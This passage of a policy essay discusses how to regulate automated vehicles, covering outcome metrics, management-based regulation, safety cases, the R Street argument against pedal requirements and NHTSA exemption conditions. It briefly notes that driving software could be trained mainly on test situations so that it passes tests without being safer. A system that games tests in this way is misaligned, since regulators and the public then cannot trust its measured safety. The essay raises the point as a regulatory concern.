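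A regulator can measure something more common instead, such as hard braking, near misses or performance in staged tests. Companies may then improve the number without improving safety. Volkswagen deliberately did this with emissions when it programmed diesel cars to recognize a test and pollute less during it. A maker of driving software could do it without deceit by training the software mainly on the test situations. Regulators can make this harder by keeping some test situations secret and changing them often, but that conflicts with makers' need to know beforehand what they have to pass.

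Coglianese and David Lazer described another option in a 2003 article, "Management-Based Regulation". If results are hard to measure and companies differ too much for one design rule, the regulator can require each company to study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and keep checking that the plan works. Food safety rules use this method because nobody can test every can of soup. UN negotiators have drafted a broader regulation on automated driving that takes a similar approach. It would require the maker to give an authority a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough, to examine.

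A safety plan can also become a feature nobody uses. A company may write 300 pages that none of its engineers open again, much as employers adopted grievance procedures that came to be treated as evidence of fair treatment. To test whether the plan affects anything, an auditor can pick a hazard from it and ask what the company changed as a result, or check whether the plan had covered a recent near miss. NHTSA is including such safety management systems in its updated guidance for automated vehicles, but the guidance is voluntary.

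### Should old requirements go before new ones arrive?

The R Street Institute (2026), a US think tank that favors free markets and limited government, supported Zoox's request to run its robotaxi without a driver's controls. It argued that requirements for pedals, mirrors and wipers reflect an assumption that a person is driving. A driverless car gets its safety from sensors, computers and backup systems instead, so applying those requirements to it "does nothing to enhance safety". Doing so could even lead to more deaths if it delays technology that might prevent some of the 35,000 to 40,000 road deaths in the US each year. The institute concluded that regulators should instead ask whether a design is at least as safe overall.

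The argument is right about most of these parts, but some of the requirements it groups together, such as those for turn signals and backup cameras, protect people outside the car. The delay is also uncertain. Waymo's success with converted cars shows that the pedal rule has not stopped automated driving, though the rule may have made it more expensive.

When the Truck Safety Coalition and two allied groups opposed the beacons, they stressed that no performance standards exist for automated trucks. Cathy Chase objected to the Zoox exemption on similar grounds. If officials delete the old requirements first, companies may have little reason to help write new ones, and a standard planned for 2029 could easily be delayed.

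An unused pedal protects nobody, but the rule requiring it lets NHTSA attach conditions to exemptions, such as Zoox's reports on stranded vehicles. NHTSA expects that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once it has updated its standards, and those conditions would then end too. If the agency dropped the pedal requirement in 2027 and had a driving standard in 2030, driverless cars would spend three years without either the pedal requirement or a driving standard.

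Keeping the pedal rule for this purpose would still be clumsy, because the conditions don't apply to converted cars. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. R Street praised the exemption process partly because it keeps federal oversight in place and produces data for new performance standards.

NHTSA could delete each obsolete requirement as soon as the removal test shows that nobody would be worse off without it. At the same time, it could apply the most useful exemption conditions to every driverless car, with or without pedals. Reports on stranded vehicles and lost connections would be a modest addition to the crash reports it already collects. NHTSA might need new powers from Congress to set rules on remote assistants or bad weather, because those rules govern how a company runs its service after the car is built.
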